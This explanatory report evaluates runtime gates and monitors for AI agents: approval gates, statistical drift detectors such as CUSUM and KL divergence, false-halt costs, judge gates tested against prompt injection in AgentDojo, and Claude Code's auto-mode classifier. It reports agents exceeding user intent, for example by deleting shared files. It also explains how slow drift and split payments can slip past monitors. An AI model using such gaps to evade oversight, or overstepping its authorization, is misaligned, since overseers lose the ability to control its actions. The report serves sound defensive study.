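Khan's repair is SoundGate, a gate that runs as a separate program outside the framework. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the identity of the run, a key that names the action (such as "pay invoice 1047") and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this run has already received permission for this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
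3. If somebody has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. When the step that paid €800 runs again, SoundGate refuses the second payment because it has the same key. When the cancelled run's thread is ready to send its transfer at second 20, the first rule blocks it. Khan calls this a *fence* against late actions. SoundGate cannot recall a payment that has already gone to the bank.

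The keys must be chosen carefully. If the tool generates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate cannot detect duplicates. If two different invoices share a key within a run, SoundGate blocks the second payment, but at least someone will notice that error.

SoundGate also lets the rest of the run continue during a pause. It would hold the email to the supplier only if the company had marked emails as needing approval, and the manager would then have to reject both the email and the payment. In Khan's main comparison, no action leaked in 1,200 runs with SoundGate, but the consequential action itself needed approval in those runs and did not in the runs without SoundGate. Part of the improvement may therefore come from attaching the approval to the right action.

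A framework could provide the same protection itself. Khan argues that if parallel branches can act independently and an approval request pauses only its own branch, then either the framework makes the other branches wait, some of their actions take effect during the pause, or a component outside the round's schedule allows or blocks each action. Switching to a different kind of engine does not avoid this choice. In Khan's tests, Temporal, a workflow engine that records completed steps, prevented repeated actions, but parallel actions still ran while an approval was pending.

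### Overhead and verification

SoundGate took a median of 53 microseconds to handle a request when it kept its records in memory, and roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when it saved each decision to disk so that a crash could not erase it. Both are short compared with the seconds a model takes to write a reply. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent requested, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. This test was small and gives little indication of how long people would take to approve actions.

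A tool that cannot reach SoundGate must refuse to act, so the design fails closed. A held action can wait indefinitely unless the company adds a program that rejects it after a deadline.

Khan formally verified a model of SoundGate's decision rules. The proofs cover any number of runs and actions and show, for example, that the model never releases a rejected action or releases the same action twice, but they do not cover the program itself. Khan therefore compared the program's decisions with the model's over 12 million random operations and found no difference. He also compared them in every state that two runs with two actions each can reach, and used another tool to test every order in which two competing threads could proceed in three small scenarios. This is strong testing, but it leaves the operating system, the network connection and the version that runs on several computers unverified.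 The work uncovered two bugs, although the paper names different pairs in two passages.

All of these guarantees depend on complete mediation, meaning that every tool must call SoundGate before it acts. The code that adds this call is only 22 lines of Python, but somebody has to find every tool that needs it. Khan therefore also had the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to SoundGate. A tool that somebody forgot to connect then produces an error instead of a payment. Actions that need no network, such as writing to a shared file, require separate restrictions.

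### Have the frameworks changed since?

Khan's results apply to particular versions, including LangGraph 1.2.7. According to LangChain, version 1.2.0 had already added time limits for single steps, but only for steps written as asynchronous functions. It also added an orderly shutdown that lets the current round finish, so an action in that round can still take effect after someone asks the run to stop.

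LangGraph has since improved the way it matches answers to approval requests. Users had reported that three tools requesting approval in parallel could receive the same identifier, which left two of them stuck. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20, released on 5 November, gives each approval request within a task its own identifier and adds a strict mode that refuses answers to requests that are no longer current. LangChain's approval feature can now pause once for each tool call. The company recommends this setting for new agents and plans to make it the default.

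These changes help a person's answer reach the right request, but they do not make the email wait for the payment. LangGraph's release notes from 3 to 20 November include nothing about holding parallel actions during a pause. The repetition when the agent resumes seems likely to stay, since it is described as intended on LangChain's forum.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds a model, describes two problems that can occur when somebody stops a run while an approval request is pending. In the first, a late click on "Allow" carries out the step anyway. In the second, the software tells the model that a person denied the request, when the stop had closed it. The model may then avoid an action that nobody objected to.

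Khan's paper is a preprint by a single author who also built the proposed repair, and other researchers have yet to repeat most of the measurements. It covers only open-source frameworks because outsiders cannot run such tests inside hosted products, but a company can test its own agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends stopping a run at each stage, including during an open approval request, a tool call and the wait before a retry. It repeats the open-approval test thirty times because some failures depend on timing. After each stop, the tester checks that no new tool has started and that no program the agent launched is still running.

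## Can behavioural drift be measured well enough to halt on?

To catch changes that leave every hash the same, a company has to compare what the agent does now with what it did at approval. Behaviour varies a little from week to week even if nothing has changed, so the company has to test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Halting on the result makes sense only if the test is usually right.

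### How much difference can chance produce?

Suppose the invoice assistant has three tools. At approval, 70% of its tool calls read email, 20% sent email and 10% made payments. Recently, the shares have been 50%, 20% and 30%. To calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the recent shares from the baseline, the company multiplies each tool's recent share by the natural logarithm of the recent share divided by the baseline share, and adds up the results:

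D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.16

The unit is the nat (0.16 nats equals 0.23 bits), and identical shares give zero.

An unchanged assistant would rarely score exactly zero, because a sample of its calls seldom matches the baseline perfectly. With three tools and n calls, the average divergence from chance is about 1/n. The probability of a divergence of at least D by chance is roughly e^(−nD), although this approximation is poor for very small samples.

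| Recent calls | Average divergence from chance | Probability that chance gives 0.16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.17 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.03% |

The company can distinguish this shift from noise with 50 calls but not with 6. It needs about 29 to bring the probability below 1%.

These figures assume that the company knows the baseline shares exactly. If it estimated them from only 50 calls, the probability in the last row rises to about 2%. The figures also assume that the calls are independent. An assistant that reads forty emails and then makes forty payments breaks this assumption, since a window of 50 calls may contain mostly reads or mostly payments. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such methods, suggests looking instead for a change in how each observation depends on the earlier ones.

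A single call to a tool the agent has never used before makes the divergence infinite, because the tool's baseline share is zero. Some designs instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of shares with their average and never exceeds 1 bit. In the example it is only 0.05 bits, so a company cannot reuse a threshold from one measure for the other.

Neither measure shows whether a change is harmful. The change may have occurred because the assistant is paying fraudsters, or because many bills fall due at the end of the quarter.

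### The cumulative-sum test

A company has to test a running agent repeatedly. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 tests on separate samples produce one false alarm on average. Larger samples make each test more reliable but take longer to collect, so a harmful change can go undetected for longer.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids fixed samples by updating a running total after every observation. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) writes it as

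S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + Z_t − μ₀ − δ)

Here Z_t is the new observation, μ₀ is its normal average and δ is an allowance for small variations. The test raises an alarm when the total S_t reaches a threshold h.

For the invoice assistant, let Z_t be 1 if a call makes a payment and 0 otherwise. The normal average μ₀ is 0.1, and the company sets δ to 0.1. Each payment then adds 0.8 to the total and every other call subtracts 0.2, but the total never falls below zero. As long as 10% of calls are payments, the total tends to fall and stays near zero. If the share rises to 30%, the total grows by an average of 0.1 per call.

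| Threshold h | Average calls between false alarms | Average calls needed to detect a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 15 |
| 3 | about 910 | 25 |
| 4 | about 4,300 | 34 |

At 100 calls a day, raising the threshold from 2 to 4 reduces false alarms from one every two days to one every six weeks, but delays detection by about another 19 calls. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites proofs that no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than this one in its standard form.

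That guarantee requires knowing what the agent will do after the change. If payments rise only to 15% of calls, the total still tends to fall, and with a threshold of 4 an alarm takes about 420 calls on average. A smaller allowance would catch this change sooner but cause more false alarms.

The method can work well on language models if the signal is strong. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a CUSUM with a learned score to find where a model's text starts to contain invented claims. At the same false-alarm rate, the CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect the change, compared with 31 for a simpler test that scored each token separately. These delays cover only the cases that were detected.

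### Comparing behaviour with the current goal

When the invoice assistant closes the accounts at the end of the month, it reads more and pays less than usual. A monitor with only one baseline can't distinguish a new task like this from drift. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed at the bank Barclays for supervising agents while they run, therefore proposes a separate baseline for each goal. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure changes in the agent's mix of tools and events. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks old and recent measurements together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

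An agent could explain away any drift by declaring a new goal, so MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour fits that goal. Keeping a separate baseline for each goal also leaves less data for each one. An agent with ten goals and 300 calls a week makes about 30 calls per goal, barely enough to detect the shift in the example above.

MI9 treats drift as a risk factor rather than a violation. Persistent drift can lead to closer monitoring, a review of permissions or human oversight. For example, if a trading agent's position sizes drift while its goal stays the same, MI9 limits those sizes until a person reviews the case. Its four levels of containment are extra monitoring, a block on new plans, the removal of tools, and a move to a simulated environment. Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that these levels fail to contain.

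Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios. Gemini models generated the scenarios and logs and judged the results, so the test involved no working agents. The 99.81% also covers the whole framework, including ordinary rules about approvals and permissions, with no separate result for drift. The reported false-positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of detections that were wrong, but before halting agents on drift, a company would need to know how often MI9 flags a healthy agent.

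### Several estimates and a kill switch

RiskGate, the system described in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, blocks an action if the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds a threshold. It measures the divergence separately for the last 300 transaction outcomes and the last 200 tool calls. To set each threshold, it simulates 5,000 samples from an unchanged agent and chooses the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. Together, the two measurements raise a false alarm in at most 1% of tests. In one worked example, the threshold for tool calls is 0.085 bits, so the invoice assistant's shift of 0.23 bits would trigger a block.

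The 1% limit applies to a single test, but RiskGate checks the divergence at every action, so a healthy agent would sometimes exceed the threshold by chance. Each window of 200 calls shares 199 with the next, so the agent might then stay above the threshold for a while and have a series of actions blocked. The limit also does not automatically apply to the thresholds that RiskGate's learning algorithm chooses.

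The kill switch responds to instability in this learning algorithm. It uses the score

0.6 z_r + 0.4 z_s

where z_r measures how unusually variable the algorithm's rewards are and z_s measures how unusually often it switches thresholds. If the score exceeds 3, RiskGate returns to conservative fixed thresholds and blocks every tool it does not class as safe. An agent can therefore drift without triggering the kill switch, and a fault in the learning algorithm can trigger it while the agent behaves normally.

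RiskGate also combines several estimates into an overall index, weighting drift at 50%, unequal treatment of customer groups at 30%, and the stability of the learning algorithm at 20%. An average can hide a failing component. In the paper's example, an agent that screens loan applications starts to reject more applicants from a minority group. At operation 300, the fairness estimate is on course to cross its limit after 181 more operations, while the overall index indicates a problem only after 1,219. RiskGate therefore also monitors each component separately.

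In another example, an attacker splits a large transfer into five payments of $4,800 to avoid a $5,000 approval limit. The divergence reaches only about 0.002 bits, far below the threshold, but a separate rule about sequences of payments catches the attack. Both examples are calculations with assumed values, not tests with real models.

### Drift in which every action is permitted

A gate that judges each call separately would allow every payment in the invoice example, whether payments make up 10% of calls or 30%. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that the decisions of such a gate cannot show whether an agent still behaves as it did at approval. The result follows fairly directly from the assumption that the gate judges each action separately. Fernandez considers this true of every practical system he knows of, but it is not true of Ray's gates, which can keep running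 totals to enforce limits such as a daily payment cap.

To detect this kind of drift, Fernandez records the agent's first 50 steps and never updates that baseline. The monitor then calculates

score = 0.40 × (change in tool use) + 0.35 × (average risk of the tools used) + 0.25 × (change in delegation depth)

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the change in tool use. Delegation depth is the number of times a task has passed from one agent to another.

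In three simulations of 300 steps, drift began at step 50 and grew gradually, without any forbidden action. After drift began, the score took 206 steps to reach the alarm threshold of 0.20 when the mix of tools changed, 80 steps when tasks passed through more agents, and 208 steps when the context changed, which also altered the mix of tools. In runs of 1,000 steps, the alarm for a changed mix of tools did not come until 744 steps after the drift began, probably because the same change was spread over a longer period.

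Fernandez also ran the monitor in n8n, a tool for automating workflows, and in LangGraph. In n8n, using scripted events, the score passed a higher threshold of 0.30 nine steps after the drift began. In six LangGraph runs, where a mock model chose the tools, it reached 0.20 after an average of 126 steps. These tests show that the software can run in such environments, but not that it can detect drift in a real language model.

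Fernandez gives no false-alarm rate, and the margin between normal and drifted scores can be narrow. In one example, the score rose from 0.15 before the drift to 0.22 after it. The formula also uses average risk rather than the change in risk. An agent approved for work with an average risk of 0.6 would score at least 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, enough for an alarm even if its behaviour never changed.

### What if the baseline is already bad?

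All these methods assume that the agent behaved properly while the company recorded the baseline. A company that recorded a baseline for Claude Code in late March 2026, when Anthropic's bug was deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, would have recorded faulty behaviour as normal. Its monitor might then have reported the repair in April as drift.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports this problem in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had to keep track of information such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses over 100 turns, and every question had an exact answer. When the full conversation stayed in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder.

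A detector needs a stable period to learn what is normal, but here the decline started immediately. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold kept false alarms within 5%. Measures that do not require the correct answers gave little warning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated answers to the same question became more alike in wording (similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98). The coherence of its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47; a model can reason quite consistently from the wrong budget figure.

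Şenol then replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state and made the questions harder at set points. The summary kept accuracy much higher. Rules developed on GPT-4o-mini worked badly on Llama and Gemma. Within 33 turns, a CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 conversations with a change for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 stable conversations for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma. Şenol later tried a modified CUSUM on accuracy that could react earlier. With Llama, it detected 14 of 18 changes but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable conversations.

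Drift is hard to measure partly because one conversation contains too little data. In simulations, a 100-turn conversation gave an 80% chance of detection only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points, but the changes in the experiment were 10 to 30 points. Pooling 18 conversations reduced the detectable drop to about 10 points. A company with many sessions a day could therefore detect a moderate decline across them that it would miss in any single one.

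The models in this test were not the strongest available, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, so the collapse in accuracy may not occur in current agents. A company would still need to find a sound baseline, and it could not measure accuracy without knowing the correct answers.

### Legitimate learning and slow change

Even a good baseline becomes outdated as an agent learns and its work changes. The company can keep the original baseline and accept alarms about harmless changes, or update it and risk treating harmful changes as normal.

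*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents asked each other 50 questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to ten questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A monitor with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms about this learning. Most of these alarms disappeared when the monitor used the latest 200 steps as its baseline.

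The researchers then had one agent replace its answers with a set phrase more and more often, until it did so 75% of the time. When this change took 10 steps, the monitor with the updated baseline detected it clearly. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved along with the agent's behaviour and the readings stayed largely within the limits. The slow change also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy, which partly recovered after the fast one.

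Suppose the invoice assistant asks for confirmation on 20% of invoices, and this share falls by two percentage points a week. With 100 invoices a week, the share often changes by five or six points from one week to the next by chance alone, so comparing each week with the previous one would probably show nothing unusual. After nine weeks the share is down to 2%, and comparing it with the baseline would easily reveal the drop.

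Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some sufficiently slow change can always escape a monitor that updates its baseline automatically. A CUSUM with an updated baseline can also absorb slow drift, while one with a fixed baseline accumulates legitimate changes until it raises an alarm. The researchers conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. Their theorem assumes that normal readings are independent and follow a stable distribution, which was not the case in their own simulation.

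Fernandez's results show the same effect in a detector that compared recent tool use with a moving history. Its score reached 0.388 after the mix of tools changed, then fell to 0.270 as the new behaviour entered that history. The score still finished above his fixed-baseline score in two of the three scenarios, although the two are on different scales.

A company could keep the baseline fixed until a person approves a new one. Gradual drift would then eventually cause an alarm, and legitimate learning would require a review. This works only if the reviewer can tell good changes from bad ones and does not approve every new baseline out of habit.

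### Alerts or automatic halts?

The evidence supports using drift to alert people, but not yet to halt an agent automatically. None of the three proposals comes with a measured false-alarm rate for a working agent. In Şenol's tests on real models, rules that suited one model often failed on another.

A company could collect the missing evidence by running a detector in the background and counting its alarms on healthy runs. A few quiet runs prove little. Şenol gives a formula for the highest false-alarm rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n healthy runs without an alarm:

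1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. The company would need 59 runs without an alarm to establish a rate below 5%, and 299 for a rate below 1%.

An automatic halt would be easiest to justify for an agent that makes thousands of similar calls a day, because a large, sudden change would stand out quickly. The company should also regularly give the agent test invoices with known correct outcomes, since the mix of tools it calls cannot show whether it pays the right people.

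A drift alarm can still justify holding a single action. If nine out of ten alarms are harmless, an alarm means a 10% chance of harm. By the earlier cost rule, that is more than enough to hold a €50,000 payment, but not enough to stop the agent from looking up a supplier's opening hours.

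## How common are false halts, and what do they cost?

An agent may pass through the same gate hundreds of times in one run, so a small error rate per check can become a large error rate per run. Suppose each check wrongly stops the run with probability a, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of N checks stops the run by mistake is

1 − (1 − a)^N

| Error rate per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks |
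|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

At a false-halt rate of 0.4% per check, a third of runs with 100 checks would end in a false halt. To bring that share below 5%, the company would need a rate of about 0.05%, or one false halt in roughly 1,950 checks.

If reviewing each halt takes €200 worth of a person's time, 100 such runs a week would cost about €6,600 in needless reviews. Restarting adds proportionally more work to long runs than to short ones. If every halted run starts again from the beginning, a job with 100 checks takes 123 checks on average to finish, but a job with 500 takes about 1,600.

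In practice, errors tend to cluster, so they affect fewer runs than independent errors would. A gate that misclassifies one kind of command will block it repeatedly, but only in runs that use it. In 100 runs of 100 checks each, an error rate of 0.4% produces about 40 errors. These would affect about 33 runs if they were independent, but only 10 if each affected run had four.

Low false-halt rates are also hard to establish. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports that a system for checking agents' actions blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false positives. By Şenol's formula, a test with no false blocks in 100 harmless actions would still allow a true rate of 3%, which would stop about 95% of runs with 100 checks. With 20 actions, the number of legitimate changes SoundGate released in its test, the true rate could be 14%.

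### The trade-off between false blocks and misses

A company can reduce false blocks by making the gate more lenient, but the gate will then miss more violations. Suppose a language model scores each outgoing email from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain personal information, and the gate blocks emails above a chosen score. The table uses invented but plausible error rates for a run that sends 100 emails, one of which breaks the rule on average.

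| Gate blocks | Permitted emails blocked | Violations missed | False blocks per run | Chance that a violation gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 5 only | 1% | 50% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 and above | 5% | 25% | 5 | 22% |
| 3 and above | 15% | 10% | 15 | 10% |
| 2 and above | 40% | 2% | 40 | 2% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 99 | 0% |

Changing the threshold only moves the company to another row. A more complex rule based on the same scores does not help either. For example, blocking scores 3 and 5 but allowing 4 would block 11% of permitted emails and miss 35% of violations, both worse than blocking 4 and 5.

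Ray uses a theorem by Neyman and Pearson to state the general result for a single decision. For any tolerated rate of misses, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks. To achieve it, the gate should first block the actions whose scores are most over-represented among violations. No combination of rules or judges using the same information can achieve a lower rate.

Better information can lower the frontier. In the email example, the gate could also check whether the recipient is on an approved list. Ray tested how much such facts help with 123 pairs of proposed actions. Both versions in a pair had the same action and the same instruction behind it, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it. A judge given only the action would pick out the unauthorized version half the time. When also given the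 source, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) picked it out in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 0.5 billion stayed at 50%, so the extra information helps only if the judge is able to use it.

Guaranteeing a low miss rate can also require far more blocking than the frontier suggests, because the company has to choose its threshold from a limited number of examples. Ray chose thresholds this way for 23 judges, using 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a target of at most 5% misses, the procedure set every judge to block everything. With a target of at most 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

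The small sample probably explains much of this. Each threshold was based on about half of the 35 violations, and with 17 examples this kind of procedure cannot certify a miss rate below 1 in 18 (5.6%), however good the judge is. The instructions also lacked the context of a real tool call, so the percentages may not apply to a working gate.

### A gate that blocked 78% of calls

Ray measured how false blocks affect an agent's work by running a small language model as an agent in AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Each of its 949 episodes combines a user's task with an attacker's instruction hidden in the data. The agent ran every episode three times: without a gate, with a strict gate that used the 3-billion-parameter judge, and with a more lenient gate that used the 7-billion-parameter judge.

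| | No gate | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | – | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| User's task completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented 41 attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks, or about 1.7 for each attack prevented. Many companies would accept that loss if the attacks involved money or private data. The lenient gate reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance.

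The number of tasks lost per attack prevented would be much higher in ordinary use, because every episode in AgentDojo contains an attack. If only one run in 100 contained an attack, and the strict gate interfered equally with the rest, the company would lose about 170 tasks for each attack prevented. Even without a gate, the agent failed three quarters of its tasks. A more capable agent would have more successes to lose, but it might also be better at finding a permitted way to finish.

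Ray used two hypothetical agents to show why logs recorded without a gate cannot predict such results. A refusal becomes part of the text the model reads, so the agent may repeat the call, try another tool or give up on the task. This changes what it proposes next, and so changes the gate's opportunities to make mistakes.

Ray looked for this effect by comparing the same 389 episodes with and without each gate. With the strict gate, 34 previously successful attacks failed, but 5 previously unsuccessful ones succeeded. With the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of these reversals may be due to chance if the agent's replies vary between runs. Either way, a company that counted only the attacks its gate stopped would overestimate the benefit.

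A gate can also take its earlier refusals into account. In a two-step example with invented numbers, where the agent may try again after a block, Ray calculated the lowest cost for three kinds of gate while limiting the risk of a violation to 5%. The cost was 1.14 for a gate with a fixed threshold, 0.86 for one that also used the current step, and 0.55 for one that used the full history. The example shows that using what happened after a refusal can halve the cost of blocking compared with a fixed threshold.

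### Gates that helped the agent finish its tasks

Blocking can also make an agent more successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested gates on simulated airline customer service, where the booking software accepts any properly formed request. If the agent requests a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, the software carries it out and reports no error. In 78% of the failures observed without gates, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

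The researchers wrote four gates that compared each proposed change with the booking records. The gates covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not yet read. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

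Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Success on the other 24 tasks rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

Some gates were better than others. The researchers counted a block as false if the correct solution to the task included the blocked action. They also included a fifth gate, outside the main set, for rules about basic economy tickets.

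| Gate | Blocks | False blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | 83% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | 5% |

Overall, 80% of blocks were correct, but the baggage gate's blocks were almost always wrong, so a company needs to audit each rule separately. Like MI9's false-positive rate, the last column does not show how many permitted actions a gate blocks. Even an accurate gate's blocks will be mostly false if violations are rare enough.

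The researchers credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. It was the only one of the five gates whose removal lowered the success rate, but the drop was just 2 points, compared with an overall gain of 12. Removing any of the others raised the rate by 3 to 6 points, including the passenger gate, which had made no mistakes. Differences of this size may be mostly noise, or some of the gates may block the same errors.

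These gates fail open, so a gate that crashes doesn't cause false blocks, but one that runs normally with a bad rule still can, as the baggage gate did. In a test on a simulated shop, another badly written gate refused corrected requests that the shop's own software would have accepted. The gates could add little because that software already enforced the shop's rules, and success fell slightly, from 40 to 37 of 64 runs.

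A correct block doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the gates raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the agent did worse with them on three tasks in which they blocked something. Nobody has repeated this test.

These results look better than Ray's for two reasons. The airline gates read exact facts from a database, while Ray's judge had to estimate from text whether an action was authorized. Also, a forbidden cancellation makes the airline task fail, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to succeed. In AgentDojo, the attacker's goal is separate from the user's, and blocking an attack does not by itself finish the user's task. The airline results may somewhat overstate the gates' benefit, since the researchers tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout.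 The explanation that came with each refusal may also have helped the agent, apart from the block.

### False blocks in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures from a widely used product. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a second language model decides instead. It judges every action except reading files and editing those inside the project, including shell commands and requests to websites.

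It does so in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.

| Test | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

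The second stage cuts false blocks to about a twentieth but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. In the 52 real cases, Claude had gone further than the user wanted, for example by deleting shared files. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

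Both stages receive the same information, so the second can bring the gate closer to the frontier but not beyond it. The model did worse on the dangerous cases when Anthropic also gave it Claude's own messages and the output of its tools. An ideal judge could ignore unhelpful text, but a real one may get distracted by it or accept the agent's excuses.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a false block seldom becomes a false halt. Claude is told why the action was refused and instructed to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. Claude Code stops and turns to the user only after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it ends the program. Anthropic notes that ending the session at every false block would be a serious problem in long tasks, which is consistent with the 33% figure at the start of this section.

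An agent that has just been blocked often tries something similar, so one false block can make another more likely. If errors were independent, the chance of three false blocks in a row during 100 checks would be less than 1 in 100,000. If each false block gave the next check a 50% chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of three in a row would be about 9%. The limit of 20 blocks is also a problem in very long sessions, because 5,000 checks would produce an average of 20 false blocks.

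At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* attributes the figure to the customer's analysis and treats it as a sign that the check is useful. The figure is not a false-block rate, because it counts both correct and false blocks. Anthropic has since made the check stricter against attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, reducing misses on them from 12% to 7%. The August account gives no new false-block rate, so the 0.4% from the earlier version may be out of date.

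### When one bad file stops everything

The rates so far describe separate mistakes, but if many agents share a gate, one faulty policy file can block them all at once. Three hours of downtime a year is only 0.03% of the time, less than a tenth of Claude Code's false-block rate, but no agent can work during those hours. Two large outages in 2025 show how this happens, although neither involved AI agents.

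Google Cloud's Service Control program checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. Ventrata, a customer whose payments were disrupted by an outage, reproduces Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). According to the report, Google added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May 2025. The code could not handle missing values, but no test revealed this because no existing policy used the check.

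On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the new check everywhere within 40 minutes. In one large region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

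Google decided to separate the functions of Service Control and make them fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check failed. If a quota check fails open, the worst result is probably that some customers exceed their share for a while. Failing open on authorization could let strangers into a customer's systems, and the report does not say whether Google would treat authorization differently from quotas.

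Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out unwanted visitors. Its bot filter scores each visitor using a file that Cloudflare replaces every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file exceeded the filter's limit of 200 entries, so the software crashed and visitors to many websites got an error page. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began.

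Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. As a result, websites that blocked suspected bots also turned away large numbers of real people. A rule for handling crashes would not have helped these websites, because the software returned an answer that looked normal.

A month later, Cloudflare said in *Code Orange* (2025) that it should not have dropped traffic by default when the bot filter failed. It finished its changes in spring 2026. If the software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no earlier file is available, the bot filter fails open. For other functions, engineers decided case by case whether reduced service was better than none. Most configuration changes now also reach a small part of the network first, and the system reverses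 them automatically if errors increase.

Keeping the last valid policy would also suit many agents, because a typo in a new file wouldn't halt them. But the old policy may lack an urgent restriction. If the company has just banned payments to a fraudulent supplier and the gate can't read the update, it would keep allowing those payments. The company could keep the old policy for reading and email but hold payments until someone fixes the file. Trying each new policy on one agent before giving it to the others would limit the damage from a policy that is readable but wrong.

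### Do people switch off a check that interrupts them?

False halts can lead users to turn off a gate, which then protects nobody. The best available evidence concerns Claude Code's permission prompts, which pause a run until the user answers. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of them, so nearly every pause ends with the action going ahead.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions altogether, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically approve certain shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are so broad that they allow almost any command.

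Other users leave the prompts on but stop reading them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

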